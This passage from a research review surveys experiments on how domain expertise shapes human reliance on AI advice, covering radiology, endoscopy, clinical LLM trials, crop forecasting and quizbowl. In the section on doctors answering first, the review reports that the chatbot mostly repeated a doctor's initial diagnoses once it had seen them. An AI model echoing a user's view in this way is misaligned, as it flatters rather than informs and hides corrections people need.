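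Participants with the extra knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their investments did no better overall. They may also have rejected more good recommendations, which would have cancelled the benefit. Or they may have known enough to doubt a loan but not enough to find a better one. Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is more positive and lists better task performance among the benefits of building domain knowledge into AI explanations.

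In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) gave all 611 online participants knowledge of one task but not of another. Participants forecast how much water two invented crops would need, based on sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For the easy crop, the researchers told them that wind mattered most and that they could ignore temperature. For the hard crop, participants had to work out the rule themselves.

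Participants first studied 20 examples that included the AI's forecasts and errors, then made 10 practice forecasts with feedback. In each of 10 paid rounds, they forecast both crops and decided, separately for each, whether to replace their forecast with the AI's, which they could not see. On average, their own forecasts were off by 8 to 9 units for the easy crop and 12 to 14 for the hard one. The AI at its best was off by about 2.5 to 3 units for either crop, so almost everyone should have delegated every forecast to it.

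Some participants saw an AI that was at its best for both crops. Others saw one that was just as good for one crop but made large, systematic errors for the other. The researchers also varied the random error in the crops' water needs, which was either small in every round, or absent in most rounds and sometimes large. The table gives the share of forecasts that participants delegated to the AI for a crop on which it was at its best.

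| Crop and type of random error | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, rare and large | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small and constant | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard crop, rare and large | 71% | 82% |

People delegated far less for the easy crop, which they understood, even though the AI forecast both crops much better than they did. Refusing to delegate did less harm there, because their own forecasts were more accurate. The hint they got about that crop may not fully explain the difference, because the crop also followed a simpler rule. To isolate the effect of knowledge, the researchers would have needed a group that forecast the easy crop without the hint.

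People delegated 11 points less on the easy crop when the AI was bad at the hard one. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of functional specificity, because the AI's errors on one crop affected how people used it for the other. People had seen the AI's record on both crops, so they didn't need to infer its skill at one from its skill at the other. Where random errors were rare and large, they estimated the AI's advantage on the easy crop about equally well whether it was good or bad at the hard one, but they still delegated less on the easy crop when it was bad at the hard one.

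For the hard crop, however, people delegated more to the AI if it was bad at the easy crop, when random errors were rare and large. This surprised Erlei and colleagues. The contrast may have made the AI's good forecasts for the hard crop more noticeable.

Knowledge helped people judge when they were better than the AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, people who forecast better than the AI delegated only 10% to 20% of their forecasts to it, while those who forecast worse delegated about 55%. On the hard crop, people delegated less in response to the AI's errors whether or not they forecast better than it did. Without a rule to follow, they apparently could not tell how good their own forecasts were.

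The expertise here was a single hint that participants had received minutes earlier, as Erlei and colleagues acknowledge. Real experts may know their own strengths better, though people often misjudge their competence.

### Less reliance or better sorting

In several of these experiments, people who knew more trusted the AI less or used it less. This would improve their decisions only if they rejected wrong advice more often without rejecting too much right advice. Nourani et al. and Bayer et al. report that knowledge affected trust, but an effect on trust doesn't show which advice people rejected. Dikmen and Burns provide better evidence because they found that people with more knowledge relied less on wrong advice. However, people would also rely less on wrong advice if they had become more suspicious of all advice.

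Erlei and colleagues found that people with a useful rule were better at deciding whether to rely on themselves or the AI. But they had to decide without seeing the AI's forecast, so they could not use their knowledge to spot a bad one.

An experiment could test how domain expertise affects trust calibration by recording what people with different amounts of subject knowledge would answer alone, then giving them right or wrong advice at random. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, compared how 11 physicians and 10 medical students dealt with right and wrong recommendations about children's fractures, but it had too few participants to detect anything except a large difference. Shaw and Nave gave over a thousand participants a mix of right and wrong advice. They expected people with little domain knowledge to surrender more readily, but could not test this because their puzzles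 required no domain knowledge.

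## Experiments with professionals given wrong advice

When a chatbot gave members of the public wrong answers to puzzles, most people accepted them. Professionals might do better in their own field, where they know enough to recognise a mistake. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors and radiographers advice that was sometimes wrong, often deliberately. More experienced participants usually resisted the wrong advice better, but in most experiments they still followed much of it.

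None of these experiments can prove that experience itself protects people from following wrong advice, because researchers can't randomly assign someone to ten years of practice. They can only compare experienced people with inexperienced people, who may also differ in age, confidence or knowledge of AI. People who were bad at the work may also have left it.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

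In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, part of a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated it and controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

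| Experience | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The "moderately experienced" radiologists had been reading mammograms for only about a year, so it isn't surprising that they did little better than the beginners. The evidence about long experience comes from five people. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the reading times from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

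Nobody read the mammograms without the program, so the table doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. The 60-point gap between the two columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If a beginner would have gotten 50% right on her own, right suggestions raised her accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If she would have gotten only 30% right, wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by about 10 points.

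The beginners gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Lee and Moray's rule is that people choose automation when they trust it more than themselves, which predicts that people with such ratings will follow almost any advice. Dratsch and colleagues also suggest that low confidence may have made the beginners more vulnerable to wrong advice.

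So the veterans may have been protected by confidence rather than by an ability to recognise bad suggestions. They were not simply more contrary, since all three groups departed from correct suggestions in 18% to 20% of cases. But a veteran who ignored the program and relied on her own reading would also have been right more often than a beginner. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed each radiologist's answer before she saw the program's.

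The ten correct suggestions at the start misled the radiologists about the system's accuracy. The system was right on 70% of the next 40 cases, and a system with that accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. Anyone who could see that all ten were right therefore had good reason to think the system was much better than it was. The radiologists' trust may have fitted the evidence they had, and experts had more of that evidence than beginners because they could check the suggestions.

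The later error rate, 12 errors in 40 cases, was also unusually high. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that it is far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The total harm depends heavily on the error rate. Among the very experienced radiologists, accuracy was 36.8 points lower with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. With that difference, average accuracy falls by about 11 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but by less than 2 points if 5% are wrong.

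However, people could be more likely to accept each error when errors are rare, because they have fewer chances to become suspicious. Lee and See describe experiments in which busy people caught far fewer failures when a system was highly reliable. The mammography experiment probably exaggerates the total harm from wrong advice in ordinary practice, where errors are rarer, but a radiologist may be even more likely to accept one of those rare errors.

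### False alarms and missed findings

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for experts. The study tested version 4 of mdbrain, a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, once with the program and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

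In this experiment, the same radiologists also read the scans unaided, which provides a comparison that the mammography experiment lacks. Each group gave 30 ratings of false alarms. The table shows how many times the radiologists rated a false alarm "certainly not" an aneurysm and how many times they recommended a follow-up MRI scan.

| Experience (three readers each) | "Certainly not", without AI | "Certainly not", with AI | MRI recommended, without AI | MRI recommended, with AI |
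|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced readers, trainees with at most a year in neuroradiology, the study of images of the brain and nerves. The changes in the other two groups were not statistically significant. But with only three people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the experts, and some of their ratings may have risen while others fell, leaving the total unchanged.

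The experts' knowledge was also closely matched to the task. All three were certified neuroradiologists, whereas the moderately experienced readers were certified in general radiology. McPeck's critics complained that he never specified how broad a "subject" was. That matters here because if the subject is radiology, both groups were experts, but only the neuroradiologists showed no shift.

The type of advice may also have helped them. A radiologist can check an alarm by looking at the marked spot, whereas a BI-RADS category applies to the whole mammogram. Sánchez hypothesizes that people benefit more from AI when its output points to something they can easily inspect.

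Most alarms would also be false in screening, because of the base-rate problem that Parasuraman and Riley describe, so a false alarm in half the scans may be less artificial than the error rate in the mammography experiment. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and that a program detects 91.2% of them and correctly clears 83.5% of the other patients. Among 10,000 patients, the program would raise about 182 true alarms and 1,617 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. A reader who accepted them all would send many healthy people for more tests.

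Doctors do not always dismiss an alarm they recognise as false. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. In a hospital, they might therefore rely on advice they don't trust and order an unnecessary scan, even though their expertise kept them from believing the false alarm.

An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews tested what happens when AI misses a breast cancer. Kim and colleagues did not test the equivalent for aneurysms. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cases less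 often and for less time.

These are omission errors, like those in Skitka's flight simulator. They may be harder for an expert to avoid than mistakes caused by false alarms. She can dismiss a false alarm by judging one marked spot, but to find a missed cancer she has to keep searching an image that the AI has apparently cleared. The experiment was small, and its cases were deliberately chosen to include many AI errors, so the 32-point loss is not a good estimate for ordinary screening.

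### Students and qualified radiographers

Radiographers take X-ray images, and some also report on them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones, using answers collected in 2021. Each participant viewed three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21, and judged whether anything was abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its verdict and level of confidence.

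The AI was ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that the researchers had trained on X-rays. It had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. For one patient, it gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' fell by 4.3, from 68.6% to 64.3%. The students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's verdict in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. By the end, both groups' trust in the AI had fallen by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. If trust alone determined how much people relied on the AI, the two groups should have reacted more alike.

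The result points the same way as those for mammograms and brain scans, but the evidence is weak. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and the figures after wrong verdicts rest on 53 answers from students and 39 from radiographers. The before-and-after comparison is also uneven, because participants first judged each image separately but then responded to the AI's verdict for the whole examination, which contained two or more images. Forty of the 94 participants did the task on a mobile phone, and only three used a diagnostic display. Participants may have relied on the AI more than usual because they could not see the images properly.

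### Specialists and other physicians

A much larger experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays, but less often than radiologists and with less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right for six patients and wrong for two, chosen at random, so the researchers could compare how physicians diagnosed the same patient with right and with wrong advice.

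Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. Radiologists rated the advice lower when told it came from the AI, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate either way. A survey of their opinions alone would have wrongly suggested that they were more cautious with AI advice. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the two sources.

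Of the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both. Of the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both. The rest in each group accepted one and rejected the other, so radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 38%.

Radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling right advice from wrong, although right advice raised accuracy over wrong advice by similar amounts in the two groups (40.1 points for radiologists and 37.5 for the others). Adding these gaps to the rejection rates for wrong advice shows that radiologists accepted about 90% of the right advice and the other physicians about 75%. Radiologists therefore rejected wrong advice five times as often as right advice (50% against 10%), while the others rejected it only about one and a half times as often (38% against 25%).

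Even specialists found some errors difficult to catch. The gap between results with right and wrong advice was large for two patients whose disease lay in known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. Gaube and colleagues suggest that wrong advice is especially dangerous when a physician doesn't know the common blind spots. They also think seeing a diagnosis first may lead physicians to look for features that fit it. In this experiment the physicians always saw the advice before answering, whereas a doctor who consults a colleague has usually reviewed the case already.

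Experience helped radiologists reach the right diagnosis overall, but it did not significantly predict who would be misled by wrong advice. Neither did any other personal characteristic the researchers measured, including people's self-reported knowledge of AI and their attitude towards it. Each person received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment measured individual susceptibility very roughly.

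### Judging the advice or accepting all of it

Three of these experiments report enough detail to check whether people scored better by judging the advice than they would have by accepting all of it. The table shows both scores for each group. The last column gives the group's break-even point, the AI accuracy above which accepting all the advice would be better.

| Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Overall | Accepting everything | Break-even |
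|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% | 70% | 49% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% | 70% | 57% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% | 70% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays: other physicians | 75% | 38% | 66% | 75% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | 90% | 50% | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| Arm and hand X-rays: students | 57% | 49% | 54% | 57% | 54% |
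| Arm and hand X-rays: radiographers | 65% | 64% | 65% | 57% | 65% |

In all three experiments, the less experienced people would have scored higher if they had accepted every piece of advice. The most experienced group in each scored higher than they would have by accepting it all, though the veteran mammogram readers did so by only about one point. These results, from three tasks and several hundred people, are fairly good evidence that experts can improve on an AI's advice when novices can't.

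The advantage depends on how poor the advice was. The break-evens for the most experienced groups are between 65% and 84%, so if the AI had been right 95% of the time, even the specialists would have lowered their accuracy by overruling it as often as they did. They would probably overrule such an AI less often, but nobody in these experiments had a long period in which to learn how accurate the AI was.

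Some of the figures are also approximate. The mammography rows are based on the assumption that the published percentages apply to the 40 cases that included errors. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one. Their radiologists outperformed a policy of accepting all advice only if at least 57% of the diagnoses they substituted for wrong ones were right.

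### Wrong advice from a language model

In the experiments with images, participants received a mark on a scan or a short verdict. A language model can produce fluent reasons for a diagnosis, and these reasons may be just as persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial that Sánchez reviews. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so they might have been expected to be careful.

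Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either the model's unaltered suggestions or ones with serious clinical errors planted in the suggestions for three of the cases. Physicians given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%.

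The 11.6-point difference is an average over all six cases, so it understates the effect of the planted errors on the three cases that contained them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points where they appeared. The effect may have been larger still for physicians who read a wrong suggestion, since consulting the model was optional.

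Because the researchers randomised the errors, they can be fairly confident that the errors caused the lower scores. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained comparison group. It also didn't include physicians working without the model, so some of the 84.9% may reflect help from good suggestions.

A course in AI literacy can remind physicians to question advice, but they still need medical knowledge to judge it, and they need to use that knowledge. Sánchez argues that checking a model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. If so, a physician who consults the model to save effort has to give up most of that saving to catch its errors.

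### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians can also judge an AI by what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether they do, using two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians couldn't use prior knowledge of either and had to learn from the results of their own treatment.

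The first experiment had 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, half labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity to it. The physicians believed that an AI had assigned the labels, but the labels didn't predict the drug's effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

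The participants gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. They also rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, although they had just seen 60 outcomes that gave it no support. Because they rated it only once, we can't tell whether their trust had been higher at the start.

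Their own decisions made the labels look right. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 others. The expected number of recoveries in each group is:

Labelled highly sensitive: 27 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 = 19.5

Labelled low sensitivity: 17 × 0.7 + 13 × 0.2 = 14.5

So the physician would see about five more recoveries among the patients the AI had called sensitive, only because she had treated more of them. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare only the patients she had treated. About 70% of them recovered in each group. As in Lee and See's loop, her reliance on the system affected the evidence she had for judging it.

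Vinas and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Physicians who treated more of the patients labelled low-sensitivity judged the drug more effective for those patients (r = .40), though the correlation can't show which caused the other. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely when deciding whom to treat.

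In the second experiment the drug had no effect on anyone. The physicians again struggled to learn that the labels were wrong, and also failed to realise that the drug didn't work.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users who were not doctors. The physicians may therefore have had no advantage over the public, though the researchers did not directly compare the two groups, and only the physicians were told that the labels came from an AI. As McPeck would have expected, medical training apparently did not give them a general skill at learning from outcomes that they could apply to an unfamiliar disease. With a real disease, a physician might know how the drug works and which patients it should help, which would give them reason to doubt the labels before treating anyone.

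## Experiments with professionals given right advice

An expert who is good at resisting wrong advice may also resist right advice. This is called disuse. It is harder to notice than overreliance because a doctor who ignores a correct suggestion makes the same mistake she would have made without the AI.

### Experts who discount advice

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. Laypeople generally gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. National-security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. They also discounted advice from people, so they may have preferred their own estimates to advice from any source.

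The professionals gave the advice too little weight. Discounting advice can be reasonable, but this advice was good enough to improve their estimates.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to assess X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history helped, but the predictions did not always help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

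To see how the two errors interact, suppose a radiologist's own reading of an X-ray gives odds of 3 to 1 that the patient has pneumonia. The AI's prediction is worth odds of 9 to 1, for or against. It already reflects everything she noticed, so the correct odds are the AI's alone. If she treats the two as independent, she multiplies the odds. If she also underweights the AI, she might treat its 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1.

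| | Correct probability of pneumonia | If she treats them as independent | If she also underweights the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with her | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| AI disagrees with her | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The errors cancel out when the AI agrees with her but add up when it disagrees, leaving her undecided about a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia. They therefore do harm in the cases where the AI would be most useful, because its advice could correct her.

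Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) found in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* that some physicians dismissed an AI's diagnosis because it contradicted the one they had already made. A physician who always does this rejects right advice whenever her first diagnosis is wrong. An experiment that used only wrong advice would miss this problem, and she would appear to judge advice very well because she would reject it whenever her first diagnosis was right.

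### Endoscopists and Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, to look for early cancer in 96 videos, once with an AI that marked suspicious areas with a heatmap and once without it.

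Roser and colleagues report that the endoscopists disregarded correct suggestions in 16% of cases. That figure is a share of all 1,034 decisions in their table, including those in which the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the endoscopists still ended up wrong in 165 of 880 decisions, or 19%. The rate was almost the same for experts (46 of 240) as for non-experts (119 of 640).

The published counts can also be used to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which cover only decisions where the endoscopist and the AI disagreed.

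| | Non-experts (18) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Right with the AI | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| AI right | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Switched when the AI was right (RAIR) | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Kept own answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

The experts began 3.6 points ahead and finished slightly behind, because they gained less from the AI. They gave up a wrong answer for right advice 28% of the time and a right answer for wrong advice equally often, so their switching didn't depend on whether the AI was right. Non-experts were slightly better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. Both groups would have scored about 85% by accepting all of the AI's advice, as its accuracy was well above their break-even points of roughly 65%.

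When an expert and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 57 of 75 cases, yet the experts kept their own answer in 54 of them. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, radiologists rejected wrong advice five times as often as right advice. Experts at reading images are evidently not always good at judging whether an AI has read them correctly.

Only four experts took part, and the difference in RAIR between the groups is small enough to be due to chance. Roser and colleagues report two other differences between the groups as significant, both with p = .042. When the AI was right, experts were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, and non-experts were more likely to change a wrong answer to a right one. These appear to be the same result stated in two ways. A chi-squared test on the 97 changes that endoscopists made when the AI was right gives the same p-value, but the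 result depends on only 11 changes from right to wrong, five by experts and six by non-experts. An exact test is more suitable for such small numbers and gives p = .056.

Roser and colleagues attribute those 11 changes to algorithm aversion. But in all 11, the endoscopist's first diagnosis was correct and the AI agreed with it. Someone who dislikes algorithms might ignore the AI's support, but has no obvious reason to abandon a correct diagnosis because of it. The two judgements came from separate rounds, so some endoscopists may have seen the video differently the second time.

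The abstract also states that endoscopists changed 9% of initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. However, 9% is the share of all 122 changes that went from correct to incorrect (11 cases). Endoscopists changed 31 of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, or about 4%.

In interviews, the endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". This feeling may sometimes have been useful. The heatmap had been stable, meaning that it stayed on the screen for more than three seconds, in 82.2% of cases where they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5% of cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. An endoscopist who distrusted a flickering heatmap would have avoided some of these errors without knowing how the AI worked.

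### Quiz players and their AI teammates

Quiz players accepted right advice far more readily. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two tournaments of quizbowl, a team trivia competition, for 23 experienced players in nine teams. The teams drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16, which other entrants had built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, then gave a final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 such decisions.

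The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. Someone who saw only the two AIs' answers and picked a right one whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%. The teams did better than that partly because they also had their own knowledge. The question writers had made this easier by choosing questions on which people and AI systems had different weaknesses.

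Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. These rates are approximate. Gor and colleagues base them on 998 and 666 cases, which add up to more than the 1,440 decisions, so the two groups can't be separate sets of decisions.

The low rate of missed opportunities is also weak evidence of how experts treat advice that contradicts them, because in most of those cases the team had no answer or was unsure of it. Teams missed 1.1% of their opportunities when they were unsure and 16.9% when they were confident.

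About half of all missed opportunities came when the team was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other AI had the correct answer. Teams rejected the correct answer in 20 of these 31 decisions (64.5%). Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but keeping their answer may have been reasonable because, as Goldman argued, agreement from a partly independent source is evidence. Gor and colleagues' counts imply at least 183 decisions in which the team was right and exactly one AI agreed with it. If those counts are comparable with the 31, a team that agreed with only one AI would have been wrong far more often by switching answers than by keeping its own.

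Knowledge of the subject was also a good guide when the AIs disagreed. One of the researchers watched recordings of the tournaments and noted why teams chose their answers. Among revised answers where the AIs did not simply agree, teams were right 90.9% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge, compared with 54.5% when they went by the AIs' confidence scores. The second figure comes from only about 11 decisions, and teams probably used their own knowledge on questions they knew more about. The difference still suggests that knowing something about the answer is a better guide than an AI's stated confidence.

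Gor and colleagues report that skilled players were better calibrated than less skilled players, with gaps of 8% and 22% respectively, presumably between confidence and accuracy. This seems to conflict with their claim that highly skilled teams were particularly prone to confirmation bias because expertise made them overconfident in their first judgements.

A well-calibrated team can still reject more right advice than an overconfident one, because it may be confident more often. Suppose two teams each answer 100 questions and feel 90% sure of every answer they are confident in. The strong team is confident in 80 answers and right on 72 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. The weak team is confident in 20 and right on 14, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If both teams refuse to change a confident answer, the strong team can reject right advice on the eight questions it got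 wrong, and the weak team on only six.

The data can't establish that this happened, because thirty-one decisions across nine teams is about three per team, too few to compare skilled teams with others. A team's skill at answering questions also didn't predict how well it used AI overall. Teams of middling skill best balanced the two kinds of error, while one strong team rejected too much right advice and one weak team accepted too much wrong advice.

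Another part of the game tested whether teams would let an AI answer without seeing its answer first. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game if it kept answering wrongly and losing them points. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and the other was a strong team that muted too readily. Teams muted too late in 73% of decisions, but when they muted too early, they did so by an average of almost ten questions in a twenty-question game. Good players could therefore lose an AI's help by giving up on it after a few bad answers.

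### Doctors, AI and the two together

A doctor working with an AI should do better than either alone if the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores, and the doctors who had it scored significantly lower than GPT-4 alone. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

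The model was an early one and many of the doctors had little practice with it, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, repeated the test with the same cases and scoring in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then compared the two analyses, pointed out where they disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

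| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups of doctors improved on the 75%. The AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant and was based on only 30 AI responses. The doctors may have been as good as the AI by the end, but there is no sign that their knowledge led to better results than the AI achieved alone.

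Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to the way their system structured the work. That is plausible, because the AI's own scores were similar in the two trials. However, practice with generative AI may explain part of the gain, since 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial were using it for the first time, compared with 8% in the later one, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary or the special version.

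Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, fell in 12, and stayed the same in more than half. Answering first also seems to have made the AI less useful. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% when it had not. If a doctor tells a chatbot what she thinks before asking for its opinion, it may repeat hers. Its agreement then adds little, and she may never see a correct diagnosis that she could have accepted.

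*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent study that used harder questions. In it, 101 general physicians wrote plans for patients whose doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The researchers scored the plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful, giving more weight to errors that could do serious harm.

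Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading models alone. Many physicians with access barely used the AI, and those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. In the transcripts, the AI often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations scored alone. Their plans must therefore have contained useful things that the AI's answers did not.

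A physician who left an action out of her plan may have thought it too obvious to write down or saved it for a later appointment, rather than rejected the advice. The scoring was strict about omissions, which gave an advantage to an AI that lists everything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not have considered part of the answer. The gap between physicians and AI therefore partly measures how thoroughly each wrote.

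These physicians were also not experts in the way the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were. They were answering questions that a general physician had wanted to ask a specialist, so they may not have known enough to recognise which suggestions were valuable. The study is better evidence about people with broad medical training than about specialists who ignore good advice in their own field.

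The same pattern has appeared in other trials. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), which tested decisions about treatment and care rather than diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Reviews of such trials find that, on average, AI improves doctors' performance on several measures of diagnosis, though the benefit varies a great deal between studies. If assisted doctors were compared only with unassisted ones, the pairs would look successful, so a comparison with the AI alone is needed to show how much of its help the doctors failed to use.

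### Justified caution or overconfidence

Experts may have good reasons to discount advice that would be scored as correct in a laboratory experiment. They are held responsible for errors, and they often know things that the system does not. Alternatively, they may overestimate their own judgement. The right remedy depends on which explanation applies, since a doctor whose caution is justified should remain cautious.

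Responsibility seems to affect how willing doctors are to change their minds. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the diagnosis. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility for the result, and another read that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with reminders about accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement about responsibility.

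| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% |
| Full | 59.6% |
| Equal | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | 71.7% |
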